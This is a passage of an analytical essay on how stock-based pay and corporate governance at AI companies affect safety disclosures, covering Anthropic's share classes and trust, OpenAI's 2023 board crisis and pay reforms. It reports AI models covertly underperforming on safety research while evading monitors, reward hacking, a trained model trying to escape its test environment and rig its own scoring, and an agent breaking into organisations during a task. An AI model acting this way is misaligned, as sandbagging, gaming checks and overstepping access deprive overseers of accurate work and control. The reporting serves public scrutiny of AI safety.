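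The wording is stronger evidence against the advertising hypothesis. Anthropic could have made Claude sound powerful by emphasising that it had hacked three organisations, but described a configuration error instead. According to Mills, the company told investors in the prospectus that it had found no evidence of the models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight. This is only partly reassuring, because Opus 4.7 did its damage while pursuing its assigned task.

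### Warnings as advertising

OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face looks more like advertising than an apology. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, called it "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". He wrote that if he had committed a computer crime, lawyers would have written his press release, not his marketing team. Johannes Klingebiel of Media Lab Bayern thought that saying a model "went rogue" moved the blame from OpenAI's staff to the model. Jake Moore, a specialist at the security company ESET, called the episode a "marketing success" that made it easier for Anthropic to admit its own incidents.

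None of them offered evidence that the publicity won customers. Hutchins's point about tone is persuasive, but a company can boast about an incident it would rather not have had. Boasting also carries legal risks. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer who founded the security company ImmuniWeb, says in SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* that AI vendors who use such incidents for marketing or fundraising "are playing with fire". If a victim files a criminal complaint, prosecutors may have to investigate.

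Investors may not find the warnings in Anthropic's IPO filing attractive. Trevor Noren of the research firm Sage Road said misbehaving models raise doubts about whether a company can keep growing, and that retail investors have "every reason to question that path", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Anthropic later completed the largest share offering on record. The warnings clearly didn't frighten investors away, but the company's revenue growth is a much simpler explanation for the demand than any appeal the warnings had.

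Anthropic's general warnings about AI are more plausibly advertising, because they are easy to make and help present the company as more careful than its rivals. Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, believes Anthropic's staff are sincere but says the company benefits from presenting safety as a problem it can work on.

Advertising is a weaker explanation for precautions that put a company at a commercial disadvantage. Amodei said in October that Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but kept them from general release until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. Until then, it offered them only to selected partners working on cyberdefence. He thinks the delay used up a significant part of Anthropic's several-month lead. He also said that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons block so much legitimate research that biologists joke about them,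 and that competitors advertise their own models as more permissive.

These are Amodei's own estimates of what his company gave up. A restricted release can also make a model seem more desirable, and he acknowledged that people could suggest an ulterior motive for each decision. But the company loses revenue when customers leave because the filters get in their way, and it could have chosen looser filters if it only wanted to sound careful.

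### Findings that embarrass the company

Companies sometimes publish findings that neither protect their reputation nor make their products sound impressive. On 4 November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. OpenAI used matched coding tasks, framed either as safety research or as research to make AI more capable. The model completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version. An older model showed essentially no gap.

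OpenAI also reported that its monitors mostly missed the behaviour and that it had not found the exact cause. This is hard to see as advertising, since few people want to buy a model that secretly does poor work. OpenAI did not play the problem down either, since staff had noticed it internally and the company could have kept it private.

Still, the report may have done OpenAI little harm. Few customers use its models for safety research, and OpenAI released a successor to GPT-6 Astra later that month. OpenAI also presented part of the behaviour sympathetically. The drop was linked to the model's ethical doubts, and OpenAI thought the model would have been right to refuse many of the tasks openly.

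Anthropic made a similar disclosure in August, while preparing to go public. In February, while training Claude Mythos Preview, it had found signs of reward hacking, which means exploiting a loophole to earn a high score without doing the task properly. It went back to an earlier version, discarding three days of training. In April the company stopped changing its training tasks for about a month to review them. It found reward hacking, broken tasks or faulty settings in more than 10% of those in use, according to ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘*.

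Anthropic's researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks where cheating was possible. In simulations, the resulting model tried to escape its test environment, attack other systems and change how its own work was scored. It had not behaved this badly before the training, and neither had Anthropic's released models.

Anthropic disclosed that a tenth of its training tasks were faulty, which is unflattering to admit to competitors and customers before selling shares. But the company published this four months after its April review, when it had already reported the break-ins and needed to explain what it was doing about them. The disclosure would be stronger evidence of openness if Anthropic had made it in April.

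Companies also publish bad news in system cards, but mostly for specialists. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October because he thought AI companies were not nearly careful enough. Mowshowitz writes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that the system card for Astra made the problems obvious to "those with ears to hear". If he is right, OpenAI did not censor the card very heavily. But it could still benefit from putting its worst findings in a long technical document that few customers will read.

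### Research that companies hold back

Former and current employees have described pressure not to publish some findings. In December 2025 Wired reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had become reluctant to release research on the economic harm AI might do. Tom Cunningham, an economist at the company, had left that September. In a parting message, he described a tension between doing rigorous analysis and acting as an advocate for OpenAI.

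Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied to staff that the company should build solutions as well as publish research on hard subjects, because it was the one putting AI into the world. A spokesperson said the team's analysis was rigorous and also covered where AI might cause disruption.

The case concerns research on jobs, but it is relevant to alignment research because the incentive is similar. A finding that AI will put many people out of work could lead to regulation, and so could a finding that a model deceives its users. Kwon's argument is reasonable as a description of how a company should spend its time, but it is a poor reason to withhold a finished study.

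Google DeepMind seems to have had more than one motive for restricting the publication of research papers. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing mainly current and former researchers, that the company had tightened its approval process for papers and could hold back strategically important ones for six months. One employee said the company had stopped a paper suggesting that Google's Gemini was less capable or less safe than rivals, especially OpenAI's GPT-4. The same employee said it had also blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT because publishing it might look like an attack on a competitor.

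The blocked ChatGPT paper suggests that Google DeepMind wanted to avoid trouble in general, not only to protect Gemini. A person close to Google DeepMind told the newspaper that the company does not block papers about security weaknesses, and routinely publishes them under a policy that gives developers time to fix the problem. The company said that its new rules preserve researchers' ability to publish. Delaying a paper to keep a technical lead is normal commercial secrecy, but stopping one because it makes the company's model look unsafe is much more serious for alignment. The evidence here that Google DeepMind stopped a paper for that reason is one anonymous account.

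The public learned of these disputes because someone involved talked to a journalist. Nobody outside the companies knows how many papers they have blocked without anyone complaining, or how many studies researchers never began because they expected a refusal. The same problem affects every comparison of how open the companies are. Suppose one company finds 20 serious faults and publishes 10, a second finds five and publishes all of them, and a third never looks. Judged by published faults, the first company looks worst and the third looks perfect. To measure what a company leaves out, someone would need to compare its internal findings with its published ones and know how hard it had looked.

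## Changing how people are paid

Before a company can disclose a fault in one of its models, an employee has to judge how serious it is, and that employee usually owns company stock. The remedies below would change what these employees own, when they receive it, or what could make them lose it.

### Cash for risk evaluators

An online post from September 2024 made the simplest proposal, to pay risk evaluators in cash. A risk evaluator is anyone whose job includes judging whether a model is safe to train, use or release. The post argued that nearly all of these people receive a substantial part of their pay in stock, which would probably lose value if their company stopped building and releasing models. They therefore risk losing a great deal of money if they raise the alarm, and paying them the same amount in cash instead would remove that risk.

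The claim about pay is well supported. The claim about the share price is less certain for short delays, since Anthropic's shares rose on the day it announced one. The share price claim is much more certain for a decision to stop releasing models, since Anthropic depends on new ones for most of its revenue.

The post's author later added that even honourable people are prone to motivated reasoning here, because it will rarely be obvious that a particular decision endangers humanity.

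Paying in cash works best for evaluators who can make the decision themselves. In the earlier example, an employee with $5 million in stock gained from a delay only if it cut the chance of disaster by more than 0.67 percentage points. If the employee held $5 million in cash instead, they would lose no money from the delay, so they would gain from any reduction in risk.

But most evaluators can only advise, and paying them in cash doesn't make it less risky to annoy a manager. In the earlier example of an employee who could only argue for a delay, the threshold was 3.3 points with stock and 4 points without it.

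The timing of pay also matters. A $1 million cash bonus that goes only to people still employed in two months discourages criticism as much as $1 million in unvested stock. To avoid this, a company would have to pay evaluators evenly through the year and give up one of its main ways of keeping them.

The proposal would prevent an evaluator's own stock from affecting how they read a test result. It would not prevent stock from influencing executives, who set launch dates, can overrule evaluators and own far more of it. The company would also have to decide who counts as an evaluator. Leaders and the staff who try to make models misbehave are obvious candidates, but a researcher on another team may happen to find a serious flaw. For this reason, one participant in the online discussion wanted to extend cash pay to all technical and policy staff.

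### Whether a costly warning is more credible

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who had suggested a similar policy, gave the strongest objection he knew of. If evaluators own as much stock as their colleagues, they also lose money when they give a warning that could shut the company down, so their colleagues have more reason to believe the warning.

Ordinary pay may also help evaluators keep their colleagues' trust. Staff may see people on a separate pay scheme as a rival group, and ignore them when they recommend something expensive. Greenblatt thought the choice depended partly on which failure was more likely, evaluators not raising the alarm or the rest of the company not listening.

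Suppose a company tests 100 models, 10 of which are dangerous. Evaluators paid in cash flag eight dangerous models and eight safe ones. Evaluators who own stock hesitate more, because a warning can cost them money, and flag five dangerous models and one safe one. The stockholders' warnings are more credible, since five out of six are right, compared with half of the other group's. But the hesitation that helps make their warnings credible also leads them to miss five dangerous models, while the evaluators paid in cash miss only two.

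Another participant replied that a sound process should not need such signals. An evaluator should estimate the risk objectively, and the company should then take actions it had chosen in advance. If the outcome depends on how loyal the evaluator seems, or on how much they gave up to give the warning, the company's risk management is broken.

Greenblatt agreed, but did not expect AI companies to have a process that good. He also pointed out that choosing the right actions in advance is difficult. He would have favoured stock if he were confident that every evaluator was an incorruptible altruist. Given what he knew of the companies, he concluded that they should pay risk evaluators in cash.

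Whether owning stock makes an employee more credible also depends on the audience. An employee who tells colleagues that a delay will hurt everyone's stock, including the employee's own, may be more persuasive than one with nothing at stake. Outsiders find it harder to tell which statements help the company, and many believe that warnings of extinction are good for business. Jacob Coxon gave up his unvested Anthropic stock when he resigned, but NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* reported that people still questioned his credibility because he had kept his OpenAI stock.

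### What cash pay would cost

Paying employees in stock saves a company cash, so some participants in the discussion doubted that AI companies could afford to replace the stock with cash. One estimated that a mid-level engineer or researcher at a large AI company earned $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in stock. At that rate, paying a thousand such people entirely in cash would cost the company around $600 million more in cash each year.

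The proposal covers only evaluators, though. At the same rate, 50 of them would cost a company $30 million a year. Pay has risen since then, but even at OpenAI's 2025 average of $1.5 million in stock per employee, 50 evaluators would cost only $75 million. Anthropic took in about that much revenue every ten hours in the third quarter of 2026.

Anthropic already pays some technical staff large cash salaries. In November 2026, it advertised base salaries of $350,000 to $850,000 for staff software engineers, according to Fore in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*.

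The chance of becoming very rich is harder to replace. Someone who received $1 million of Anthropic stock at the company's end-of-2025 valuation held about $4.7 million at the listing price, $3.7 million more than an evaluator who had taken the same amount in cash. A fixed premium is a better way to make up the difference than a bonus that follows the share price, which would bring back the conflict of interest. Even if a company paid its 50 evaluators twice the value of the stock they gave up, it would spend $150 million a year, which a company of Anthropic's size could easily afford.

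### Joe Carlsmith's decision to accept stock

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written extensively about AI risk, joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character. He wrote that the technology Anthropic was building had a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future. The person who made the cash proposal then asked him why he felt comfortable taking stock when his work might lead him to conclude that further training was unsafe.

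Carlsmith accepted that stock created a real conflict of interest. He thought it could bias a person's judgement, and could also lead someone who saw the risk clearly to put shareholders' interests above the world's. He believed refusing the stock would go far towards solving the problem and would show outsiders that he had no such financial stake.

He took the stock anyway, for the time being, because it was too much money to turn down casually. He could donate a lot of it. He also valued security, the freedom to change careers or fund his own projects, and the ability to help his family and perhaps raise children. A salary also creates bias, since an employee may keep quiet to avoid losing it. He planned to maintain enough financial security to leave Anthropic or withstand a fall in its stock, and to reconsider his decision as he learned more about the job.

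Carlsmith was unusually frank about his private reasons, most of which are reasons for wanting a lot of money. Cash would serve those nearly as well as stock. His reasons are a good defence against the demand that individual employees give up most of their pay, but a weak argument against a company policy of paying evaluators the same total in cash. He too distinguished between what individuals should give up and how companies should pay, and he warned that simply paying safety staff less would drive away researchers who care about both safety and money.

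His plan to reconsider has a weakness, because he would be judging whether the stock had biased him while still holding it or expecting it to vest.

Another Anthropic employee who owned stock thought the stock explained only a tiny part of their bias. They could not remember thinking about its value when they argued internally for something that would cost the company money. Friends, status and the fear of being wrong seemed to influence them much more, and they guessed that living in Berkeley instead of San Francisco affected a person's views about AI at least ten times as much as owning stock did.

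Someone replied that people do not notice everything that influences them, and the employee accepted that outsiders had good reason to doubt the employee's account. Social pressure may well matter more than stock, but a company can use a new contract to change how it pays someone, and social pressure is much harder to remove.

### Pledges to give the stock away

The Anthropic founders' pledge to give 80% of their stock to charity would be worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) traces the pledge to an essay in which Dario Amodei argued that people who grow rich from AI have a responsibility to address its economic consequences. The founders did not intend the pledge to deal with a conflict of interest.

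*'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) points out that the prospectus describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not decided when they will give or to whom. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told KSL that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

A donor who keeps the promise still has a reason to want the share price to rise. Anthropic strengthens that reason for its staff by matching their donations with more stock. It gives three shares for every share that longer-serving employees pledge and one for every share that newer employees pledge, up to a limit. About half the staff take part, according to Canelakes.

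Suppose a longer-serving employee has $5 million in stock and pledges half of it. Anthropic adds $7.5 million, so charities can expect $10 million and the employee keeps $2.5 million. A delay that takes 2% off the share price now costs the employee $50,000 instead of $100,000, but it also costs the charities $200,000. If the employee cares about the charities' money as much as their own, they would count the loss as $250,000, two and a half times what it would have been without the pledge.

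A pledge to donate therefore weakens the conflict for people who mainly want money for themselves, and can strengthen it for people who mainly want to do good. Committed donors may also care more about preventing a disaster, so they could still support the delay. But they would have a more respectable excuse for opposing it, because the money might save lives.

Employees giving up all their stock would not fully solve this problem. The Anthropic employee who doubted that stock biased them had made a legally binding pledge to give half of it to charity. They pointed out that their colleagues owned far more stock in total and planned to support similar causes. The employee would therefore have almost as strong a charitable reason to want Anthropic to succeed even if they owned no stock.

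Anthropic's own charitable fund depends even more on the share price. The company has committed 5% of its shares to the fund, and its board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a baseline, according to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). The baseline is reportedly the $83 listing price, so the next addition could come at $124.50. The initial 5%, or 846.8 million shares, was worth about $70 billion at $83. If the board added the extra 2% at $124.50, the fund would hold about $148 billion, so a 50% rise in the share price would more than double the money for charity.

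Anthropic presents this as an advantage because the public gets a larger share of the company as it grows. This also gives directors and staff a charitable argument for growth, and it gives nonprofits that hope for donations a reason to soften their criticism of the company.

A binding gift works better if the charity receives the shares soon and sells them at once. The donor then has no stake in those shares, and the charity no longer depends on their price. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so for now the value of their pledges still depends on the share price. Donors may also keep their influence after giving. According to Sataua, the founders could give away 98% of their shares and still help control Anthropic's votes.

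### Stock that pays only if AI turns out well

OpenAI's former profit cap limited how much investors could earn, regardless of whether the company's models were safe. A participant in the cash-pay discussion suggested "windfall equity", which would pay out only if AI safely and greatly improved the world. A more modest version would cancel an employee's stock if the company's models caused serious harm.

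The earlier cyberattack example shows why this could help. The attack cost outsiders $1 trillion but took only 10% off the company's share price, while a delay to prevent it would have taken off 2%. The table compares four ways an employee could hold $5 million, assuming the attack does the employee no other harm.

| What the employee holds | Cost of the delay | Loss if the attack happens | Cut in risk that makes the delay worthwhile |
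|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stock | $100,000 | $500,000 | More than 20 points |
| Cash | Nothing | Nothing | No financial reason either way |
| Stock that the company cancels after a serious attack | $100,000 | $5 million | More than 2 points |
| Deferred cash that the company keeps after a serious attack | Nothing | $5 million | Any cut |

The delay benefited society as a whole if it cut the risk by more than 1.8 points, so cancellable stock gives the employee almost the right incentive. Cancellable stock has no such advantage over ordinary stock if AI kills everyone, because both would then be worthless.

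It would be hard to judge whether the conditions had been met. Someone would have to decide whether a model had caused an attack, perhaps years later and against the wishes of thousands of staff who own shares. "Windfall equity" would be harder still to judge, because people disagree about what a good outcome is and might wait decades to see one. It would also pay nothing if the world decided never to build very powerful AI, so its owners would have a financial reason to oppose a permanent ban, even if a ban was the safest choice.

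Another suggestion was to pay evaluators nothing until events proved them right, and then give them a huge prize. As one reply pointed out, this would exclude good evaluators who had no other income, and evaluators who were short of money would be easier to pressure. The prize also couldn't reward a correct prediction of extinction, since nobody would be alive to collect it.

Cancellable stock removes the financial incentive to give too little weight to harm to outsiders in decisions about testing and release. But it gives employees a stronger reason to conceal harm they discover. An employee who found that a model had quietly broken into a hospital's systems would lose $5 million if anyone else found out.

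### Pay that a company can take back

A company can avoid rewarding secrecy by reclaiming pay from people who hid a fault or ignored a required test, but not from those who made honest mistakes. Banks have used deferred and reclaimable pay since the 2008 financial crisis, because a risky loan can look profitable for years before it fails. In 2015, UK regulators began requiring banks to be able to reclaim senior staff's bonuses for at least seven years.

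The case of Wells Fargo, an American bank, shows that this remedy can be forceful but slow. After its staff opened large numbers of accounts that customers had not asked for, the board cancelled or took back about $69 million of former chief executive John Stumpf's pay. The threat of losing the money had not stopped the practice, and the board acted only once the scandal was public, in 2016 and 2017, although journalists had reported in 2013 on the pressure to meet sales targets.

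AI companies would find it hard to reclaim an evaluator's pay for a misjudgement, because the misjudgement may never come to light if nothing goes wrong. They would therefore need someone to check old evaluations at random, including those of models that seemed to behave well.

Deferred pay would also need protection against misuse. OpenAI's old exit agreements let it cancel the vested stock of people who refused to promise not to criticize the company, so a company can use its power to take back pay to control critics. An independent body should decide when to reclaim money, and the contract should say that criticism is never a reason. Without those limits, deferred pay would make evaluators more careful about their tests but also more afraid to speak out or resign.

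Deferred cash is better than deferred stock for evaluators. A fixed sum gives them something to lose if they hide a danger, but doesn't make them richer when the share price rises.

### Bonuses for safety

Microsoft began linking executives' pay to security in 2024, after state-backed hackers from China and Russia broke into its systems. Its president, Brad Smith, told Congress that a third of the individual-performance part of senior leaders' bonuses would depend on their work on cybersecurity. Chief executive Satya Nadella also asked for a smaller cash bonus that year because of the breaches, and received about $5 million instead of nearly $11 million.

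This made the priorities clear to Microsoft's leaders, but the sums were small compared with their stock. Nadella's stock awards for the year were worth about $71 million, so an 8% fall in their value would have cost him as much as the smaller bonus did. An Anthropic founder with $19 billion in shares loses $380 million if they fall 2%, and no plausible safety bonus could offset that. A bonus could have much more influence on a team leader with $1 million in stock, who would lose only $20,000 from the same fall.

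A badly chosen measure can also reward the wrong thing. Transocean, an offshore drilling company, gave its executives safety bonuses for 2010, the year in which an explosion on its Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 people. The executives later gave the bonuses to a fund for the victims' families. The year had been Transocean's best for safety by the company's own statistics. A company-wide incident rate can improve in a year with a catastrophe because minor accidents greatly outnumber major ones.

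AI companies could easily repeat this mistake. A bonus for having few known faults in a model encourages staff to stop looking for them, and a bonus for each fault found encourages staff to report trivial ones. A company that followed Holmstrom and Milgrom could reward a team for finishing an agreed set of tests before launch or for fixing serious faults on time, and pay a fixed sum to the people searching for unknown dangers.

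A safety bonus mainly affects daily work such as testing, because it makes some careful tasks pay as well as a launch. The people who make the big release decisions still have far more to gain from their stock than from the bonus. The bonus also discourages disclosure if publishing a fault reduces it.

### Asking candidates about the stock price

A company can also try to hire people who care less about money. Anthropic gives every candidate a culture interview. One applicant told Axios that their interviewer asked how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero.

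Interviewers work from suggested questions rather than a fixed script, so other candidates remember a more general question about safety and revenue. Two former employees said the question had not always been part of the interview. Posts on Blind, an anonymous website for workers, suggest that Anthropic was asking it by 2025. Dario Amodei has reportedly worried that some newer employees are joining for the wrong reasons.

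One candidate wrote on Blind that they had honestly said they would not be happy, and that the interviewer "didn't seem to like that answer". The question's main weakness is that anyone can say they would accept the loss, and a job offer that may be worth millions of dollars gives them a reason to. According to Fore, some candidates spend more than $4,000 on private coaching, and a coach can easily teach them the right reply. Interviewers who mark down candidates for admitting they would mind may select for people who are good at pretending.

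The question may still discourage some people who care only about money from applying. But it can't remove the financial stake of those who join, and a sincere answer at the interview is a poor guide to how someone will feel after four years, with $10 million in stock and a family used to the income. The question could also fill the company with people who believe so strongly in its mission that they struggle to imagine that stopping is the right decision.

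Anthropic's request that job candidates accept a large loss may be most useful after they are hired. An employee who argues for an expensive delay can remind their manager that the company asked them to accept a far greater loss before hiring them.

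## Giving control to people without a financial stake

A company can let its employees keep their stock but give the final say to people who own none. OpenAI tried this by putting a nonprofit board in control of the company. The board's outside directors held no stock, and the board had no duty to increase shareholders' profits. In November 2023 the board fired the chief executive, but he returned to the job within a week.

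### Sam Altman's dismissal and return

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Employees were then waiting for a tender offer that valued the company at about $86 billion. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned and Altman came back. Microsoft had offered to hire Altman and Greg Brockman and, according to the letter, had promised jobs to all other employees too.

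Altman returned within five days, after pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and staff who owned valuable equity, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. Most of the directors who had removed him left the board (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026).

The share sale gave many employees a strong reason to want Altman back. Someone who expected to sell $1 million of stock would get nothing from the sale if investors withdrew because OpenAI was collapsing. Signing the letter carried little risk for that person, as long as the board gave in.

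But we can't tell from the signatures how many people reasoned like this. More than nine in ten employees signed, so the signers must have included many recent hires with little or no stock to sell. They may have been protecting their unvested stock, or they may not have wanted to stand out by refusing, as Leopold Aschenbrenner did. Loyalty is just as plausible a motive, since Altman had led the company through the success of ChatGPT and many staff probably trusted him more than directors they rarely met. Comparing the order in which people signed with how much stock each of them owned would help to separate loyalty from financial motives.

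The board also gave OpenAI's staff no detailed reason for the dismissal, and a later independent review found that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not a concern about AI safety. Employees therefore never had to choose between their stock and a safer model. The board asked them to risk a great deal of money without explaining why, and even those who cared little about the money had no obvious reason to support it.

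Microsoft said it would match employees' pay, so they could leave without expecting to lose everything. The offer made their threat to leave believable, but it doesn't explain why they were angry.

The share sale probably made the revolt larger and faster, while the board's silence better explains why almost nobody defended the directors. They had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not run OpenAI without its researchers or Microsoft's computers. The researchers and Microsoft were both "superstakeholders", in the Harvard chapter's term.

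### Anthropic's five classes of shares

During the crisis, Anthropic's investors and clients kept asking its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there, and he told them it could not. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing its governance, said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that she thought it could.

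Anthropic addresses this problem with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, made up of five people with no financial stake in the company. In 2023 the trust chose one of five directors, and Anthropic planned for it to choose a majority later. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the lawyers who drafted the arrangement, calls it a "novel arrangement" that would give experts in AI and ethics a role in choosing the board.

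Anthropic divided its stock into five classes when it listed in November 2026. The table draws on Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*.

| Class | Who holds it | Share in profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other ordinary shareholders | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total |
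| N | Amazon, Google, other business partners and Anthropic's charitable fund | Yes | None, except where the law requires them |
| T | The trust (one share) | No | Elects and removes a majority of directors |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | No | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the other directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Limited matters only |

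The Class F share gives the founders control of ordinary shareholder votes, however much new stock Anthropic sells. They own about 1.7 billion Class A shares, roughly a tenth of the company. Each remaining founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei need the support of two of the other five. If no majority of the founders agrees, the share follows the split among Class A votes, and the public could decide the outcome.

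Class F has no expiry date and ends only after the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compared drafts of Anthropic's prospectus and found that the first had no founder share and left control with the trust. Anthropic added the founders' majority later, while it was preparing to bring in public investors.

The trust's Class T share pays no dividend, so the trustees gain nothing when Anthropic grows. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Four of the five seats had occupants in late October:

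- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security

Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the trustees look like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". They are well qualified to notice when an executive is avoiding a question, but would probably need someone else to judge whether a test of a model was any good. Kevin Frazier, who directs a law programme on AI at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people was "a gamble of sorts" on their character. He also said that the founders had helped to choose the first trustees.

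According to Mowshowitz, Class E gives employees votes almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. If one employee has pledged $50 million of stock and another $1 million, the first has about 50 times as many votes. This favours generous people, but also early employees, who had far more stock to pledge. A safety researcher who joined last year and owns little stock has hardly any say.

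### Who chooses the directors

The trust has less control over the fourth board seat than most accounts suggest when they say it elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a summary of a CTV News story, explains that the trust elects three directors by itself and nominates a fourth, who can't join or leave the board without the consent of the board's nominating committee. The founders are expected to control that committee, and Daniela Amodei sits on it. KSL reports that she can serve on it because Nasdaq exempts companies with a controlling shareholder from the usual requirement for an independent committee.

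Directors chosen by the trust held a majority on the board only briefly in 2026. The trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, on 14 April, and Anthropic said this gave the trust's directors a majority, as the business ethicist Ewan Kingston noted. One of these directors resigned in May. According to the online writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the seat was still empty in early October, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. The company's charter at the time let the chief executive break ties.

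An empty seat can turn a majority into a tie. If the listed company kept the same rule on ties, the founders would gain from any delay in filling the seat, and their own committee could cause the delay.

### A dispute over delaying a release

Suppose Anthropic has trained a new model that sometimes hides its reasoning from the people checking it. Safety researchers want two more months to find out why. The chief executive wants to release it on time because a rival is about to launch something similar, and a delay would lower the share price by 2%.

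The chief executive would probably decide first. Frazier said he had seen no explicit requirement in Anthropic's prospectus to refer such a decision to the board. The trust couldn't step in directly. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the prospectus denies the trust any authority over daily management or strategy. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) describes the trust as able to stop company decisions, but the trust could do so only through the directors it elects.

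The board could overrule the chief executive or dismiss him. Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, sit on its safety and risk committee, so they would be the natural people to raise the matter. If all three of the trust's own directors voted for the delay and the other three voted against it, the seventh director would decide. If that seat were empty, the result could depend on the tie-breaking rule, and the chief executive might break a tie over his own decision.

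If one of its three directors sided with the chief executive, the trust could replace that director, but it would need the nominating committee's consent to replace the seventh. Finding a new director and holding another vote could still easily take more than two weeks, and the model might be on sale by then. Before the listing, Anthropic's charter required the company to warn the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. A similar warning before major releases would give the trustees time to act.

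The people with the most influence over the decision would also lose the most money from the delay. The figures below use the $83 listing price.

| Who | Power over the release | Cost of a 2% fall in the share price |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | Run the company and control the election of three directors | About $400 million each |
| Trustees | Can replace directors | Nothing |
| Other employees | Advise, object or threaten to leave | About $880,000 on average |
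| Amazon and Google | Almost no votes, but supply computing power and money | More than $2 billion each |
| Public investors | Can't outvote the founders | 2% of their holding |

Business partners can have power even without votes. One exhibit to the filing lets Google tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). A delay that caused Anthropic to miss a target could cost it far more than the lost sales, so even directors who own no stock would have to consider the deal. Anthropic describes only the trustees as financially disinterested, which leaves open how much stock the directors they elect may own.

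The same structure works much better when the founders favour caution. If the chief executive wanted the delay, investors who opposed it could sell their shares or complain, but couldn't elect new directors to reverse it. Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus that it may make choices that conflict with its "short, medium or long-term financial interests", as The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports. Anthropic's founders used this freedom when they postponed a training run in November.

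Anthropic is therefore well protected from impatient investors, but much less protected if its founders are impatient. The main safeguard against that is still the founders' character, and they have some of the largest financial stakes in the industry.

### Whether founders and employees can overrule the trust

Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. If that is right, people who own a lot of stock could remove the main check exercised by people who own none.

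Critics had a similar worry long before the listing. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* said that shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust and that Anthropic had not published the details. Fortune (June 2026) described an academic paper that also said a supermajority of investors (a set share well above half) could end the trust.

The writer loops did not find this power in the charter Anthropic adopted in September 2026. The charter allowed the trust's share to become ordinary stock only if the trust and large majorities of several classes of shareholders agreed. Loops inferred that any way to dissolve the trust must be in the trust agreement, which was still secret. Anthropic changed its share structure again for the listing, so the September charter can't show what the founders and employees can do now.

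Accounts of the prospectus are consistent with Mowshowitz's reading but don't prove it. Popular AI says that Class E carries votes on "specified protections", and the trust's powers are an obvious candidate. KSL reports that the filing allows for the trust's share to disappear or pass to someone else, to "preserve long-term flexibility". But neither account describes a vote by which founders and employees could defeat the trust, or says how large a majority they would need. The claim is a knowledgeable reader's interpretation of the filing, and the exact terms matter because a rule that required 85% of employee votes would be very different from one that required half.

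Even if overriding the trustees were easy, it would be a poor way to win a dispute over one release, because it would take time and attract publicity. The possibility of an override could still influence them. If they believed that founders and staff would abolish the trust for forcing a six-month delay, they might settle for one month and keep their power for a more serious case. OpenAI's directors faced a more direct threat in 2023, when most of the company's staff said they might leave unless the board resigned.

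The trust's position should strengthen as founders leave. Once their Class F share ends, nobody will have a built-in majority of the general vote. Directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, which will make it hard for investors to replace the board quickly. But Anthropic expects AI to become extremely powerful within a few years, and the founders may still be in charge when the most important decisions arise.

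### The OpenAI Foundation's powers

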